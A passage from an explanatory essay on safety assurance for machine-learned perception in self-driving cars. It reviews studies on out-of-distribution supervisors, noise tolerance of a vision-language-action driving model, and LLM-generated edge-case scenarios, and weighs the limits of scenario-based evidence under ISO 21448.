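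In their comparison, Henriksson and colleagues found that a supervisor's performance can change considerably while the classifier's accuracy stays almost the same. They saved each classifier after every tenth pass through the training data and tested the supervisors on every saved version. They measured each supervisor by the probability that it gives a random unfamiliar picture a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, this probability varied by as much as 10% for the everyday photographs and 20% for the house numbers. Poor tuning might explain some of this variation but not all of it, because the simplest supervisor has nothing to tune and its results varied too. The training results didn't indicate which version would work better with a supervisor. A team that retrains a detector therefore has to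 test its supervisor again, even if the detector seems to perform as before.

For the same reason, old test results don't carry over to a retrained detector. Suppose a car has met one pedestrian per kilometre for 300,000 kilometres without a dangerous miss. By the formula for failure-free tests, this shows with 95% confidence that the car dangerously misses no more than one pedestrian in 100,000. The team then retrains the detector and repeats 1,000 of the old encounters, again without a dangerous miss. At the same confidence, this shows only that the new version's rate is no higher than about three in 1,000, which would allow about 900 dangerous misses over the original distance.

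Replaying all the recordings would restore much of the evidence about perception. Manufacturers can also choose repairs that do not change the learned model. For example, keeping the car off roads that may flood does not change how it detects pedestrians elsewhere, although it can change which roads and road users the car encounters.

### Noise limits for a model that drives

Some engineers now apply the scenario method to models that do much more than detect objects. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, explains in words what it is about to do, and outputs a path for the car. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of NVIDIA study how much disturbance such a model tolerates in different driving situations. They call their analysis exploratory because no automotive safety standard covers these models yet.

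The study tested one model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded clips. It ran each clip once unaltered and eight times with a disturbance: four strengths of random noise, two of fog, one darkened version and one brightened version. The noise strength σ is the standard deviation of the random values added to the pixels. The limit for a situation is the highest tested σ at which the average distance between the model's path and the real one grows by less than 15%.

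For all clips together, the limit was 50. Broken down by situation, the results were:

| Situation | Clips | Limit for σ | 95% interval | Severe deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
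| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |
| Edging to the right | 7 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |

The last column gives the share of tests with a changed explanation in which the path also deviated very far from the undisturbed path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single noise limit is too crude for an ODD, and that each situation needs its own noise limit and severity figure. The model tolerated more noise at a stop signal than when keeping its lane, but when its explanation changed, a severe deviation was four times as likely. They suggest that a traffic light remains visible through heavy noise, whereas the model needs fine detail to judge its position in the lane.

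The point about severity is useful, but the differences between the limits are uncertain. The intervals all overlap, and 70 was the strongest noise tested. For the clips with a classified situation, the overall limit was 50 rather than 70 only because the average error at 70 was 2.214 metres, 5 millimetres over the budget of 2.209 metres. An error within the budget would have removed much of the contrast. The account of failures at intersections as rare but severe also fits poorly, because the model changed its explanation in 36% of the tests at intersections and only 26% in lane keeping.

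An average can also stay within 15% while the results for a few clips are far off. "Severe" refers to the distance between two paths, and nobody determined whether the car would have hit anything.

The study keeps to the scenario method by choosing triggers that engineers can describe and measure. Noise and fog are sensible choices, but a table of such triggers would not include a one-pixel shift or a construction worker's jacket. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that driving models of this kind, used without further training, do not produce a reliable measure of their own uncertainty. The usual ways of adding one require retraining the model or accessing its parameters, and a company that buys the model may have neither option.

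The written explanation seems to offer a substitute. When a disturbance changed the explanation, the path deviated on average more than five times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. How much the wording changed made no difference. But detecting a change requires comparing disturbed pictures with clean ones, and a car driving through fog has no clean pictures.

### Scenarios written by language models

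A language model's training text describes far more situations than any team of engineers will think of, so the model might help to find scenarios nobody has listed. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tried this with a simulated robot in a round room. The robot has to visit numbered tiles along the wall in order without hitting obstacles, which it senses with seven lidar beams. The robot had learned this task in 15 million random scenarios.

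Hodge and colleagues used two language models to generate 512 layouts of tiles and obstacles for a robot. One model proposes a layout, the second criticises it, and the first revises it. The robot then attempts the layout 50 times. If the robot fails often enough, the first model writes similar layouts next; otherwise it writes something new. The whole process runs on a laptop. They compared the 512 layouts with two sets of 512 random ones.

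The robot failed more often and had more collisions in the generated layouts. In the worst layout, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it collided 89 times in 50 attempts and ran out of time in 15 of them. The model's description of each layout also helps engineers see what the bad ones have in common.

It is less clear that clever design explains the model's results. The model usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random layouts contained fewer on average. A fairer comparison would place ten obstacles and 20 tiles at random. The robot was also not hard to defeat. It failed in roughly a fifth of the attempts even in random layouts, and it had trained only with obstacles of size 1, while the test layouts allowed sizes up to 3.

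Hodge and colleagues count each layout that leads to a safety violation as an unknown hazardous scenario that has become known. Nobody knew beforehand how the robot would fare in those layouts, but ISO 21448 has a separate area for unknown scenarios mainly because of situations the engineers had not considered at all, such as the ice plate on the truck. In the experiment, the engineers had fixed the room and the kinds, number and sizes of the objects in advance. They had even given the model dense clusters of obstacles as an example of what to look for. Every layout was therefore a new combination of known parameters, much like 42 km/h and 31 metres in the crossing pedestrian scenario.

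A simple test of whether a scenario is of a new kind is whether the team could have produced it by choosing values for parameters it already had. If so, the search has explored a known kind more thoroughly, which is valuable but doesn't reveal unknown kinds. A language model could produce a new kind of scenario by proposing a parameter that the team lacks, such as what a pedestrian is carrying. The software in this experiment prevents that by checking each layout against a fixed format and treating any additional field as a mistake by the model. It would reject a layout that included a mirror, for example. The check is sensible because the simulator could not process the mirror, but somebody should read the rejected proposals.

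Even a more liberal generator would describe scenes in words and coordinates. It might include the bear costume in a scene, but it could not find the row of pixels that makes a detector lose the person wearing it unless the simulator rendered images realistic enough to cause the same failure.

### The case for scenarios and the case against them

Defenders of ISO 21448 can accept nearly all of this evidence. The standard has an area for what engineers do not know, and it calls for evidence about outcomes as well as causes. A count of false braking during a test drive includes braking triggered by a misread sign and braking triggered by a one-pixel shift. Nobody has to describe either trigger, the two need not resemble each other, and the detector need not have registered anything unusual. The four premises are therefore largely unnecessary for judging whether the total risk is acceptable.

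The objection is that the count applies to only one version of the system. Developers improve a learned detector by retraining it, and after each retraining they need either a new count or a reason to trust the old one. The available reasons are that the retrained detector passed the old scenarios and that the change should not affect the rest. These again assume that the detector handles similar scenarios alike and that repairing one failure does not cause others. A catalogue of thousands of solved scenarios can therefore lead to more confidence in the current version than the evidence supports.

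This problem is more serious for rarer hazards. The fleet of 3,000 cars in the earlier example needs only half a day to check each new version against a tolerated rate of one false braking per 100,000 kilometres. For a tolerated rate of one event per 100 million kilometres, it needs 500 days, and few manufacturers will go that long without changing their software. Evidence about outcomes for the rarest and worst events therefore usually arrives after the version it describes has been replaced.

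The premises hold to different degrees. Engineers can describe many persistent failures, such as those caused by clothing, colour or a coarse image, but often only after someone has found them. Similar scenarios give similar results more reliably over a whole drive than in a single frame. Supervisors can reject obviously foreign objects, such as a cube on a country road, but they may also reject a construction worker. The premise about repairs is the weakest for learned perception, because neither the size of a change nor stable accuracy shows what else has changed.

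SMIRK's developers could easily add construction workers to the training pictures and retrain the detector and the supervisor, which would probably reduce the misses. But the results for the businesswoman and the child would then be from the previous version, and the engineers would have to verify both again, along with a new figure that neither network had seen.
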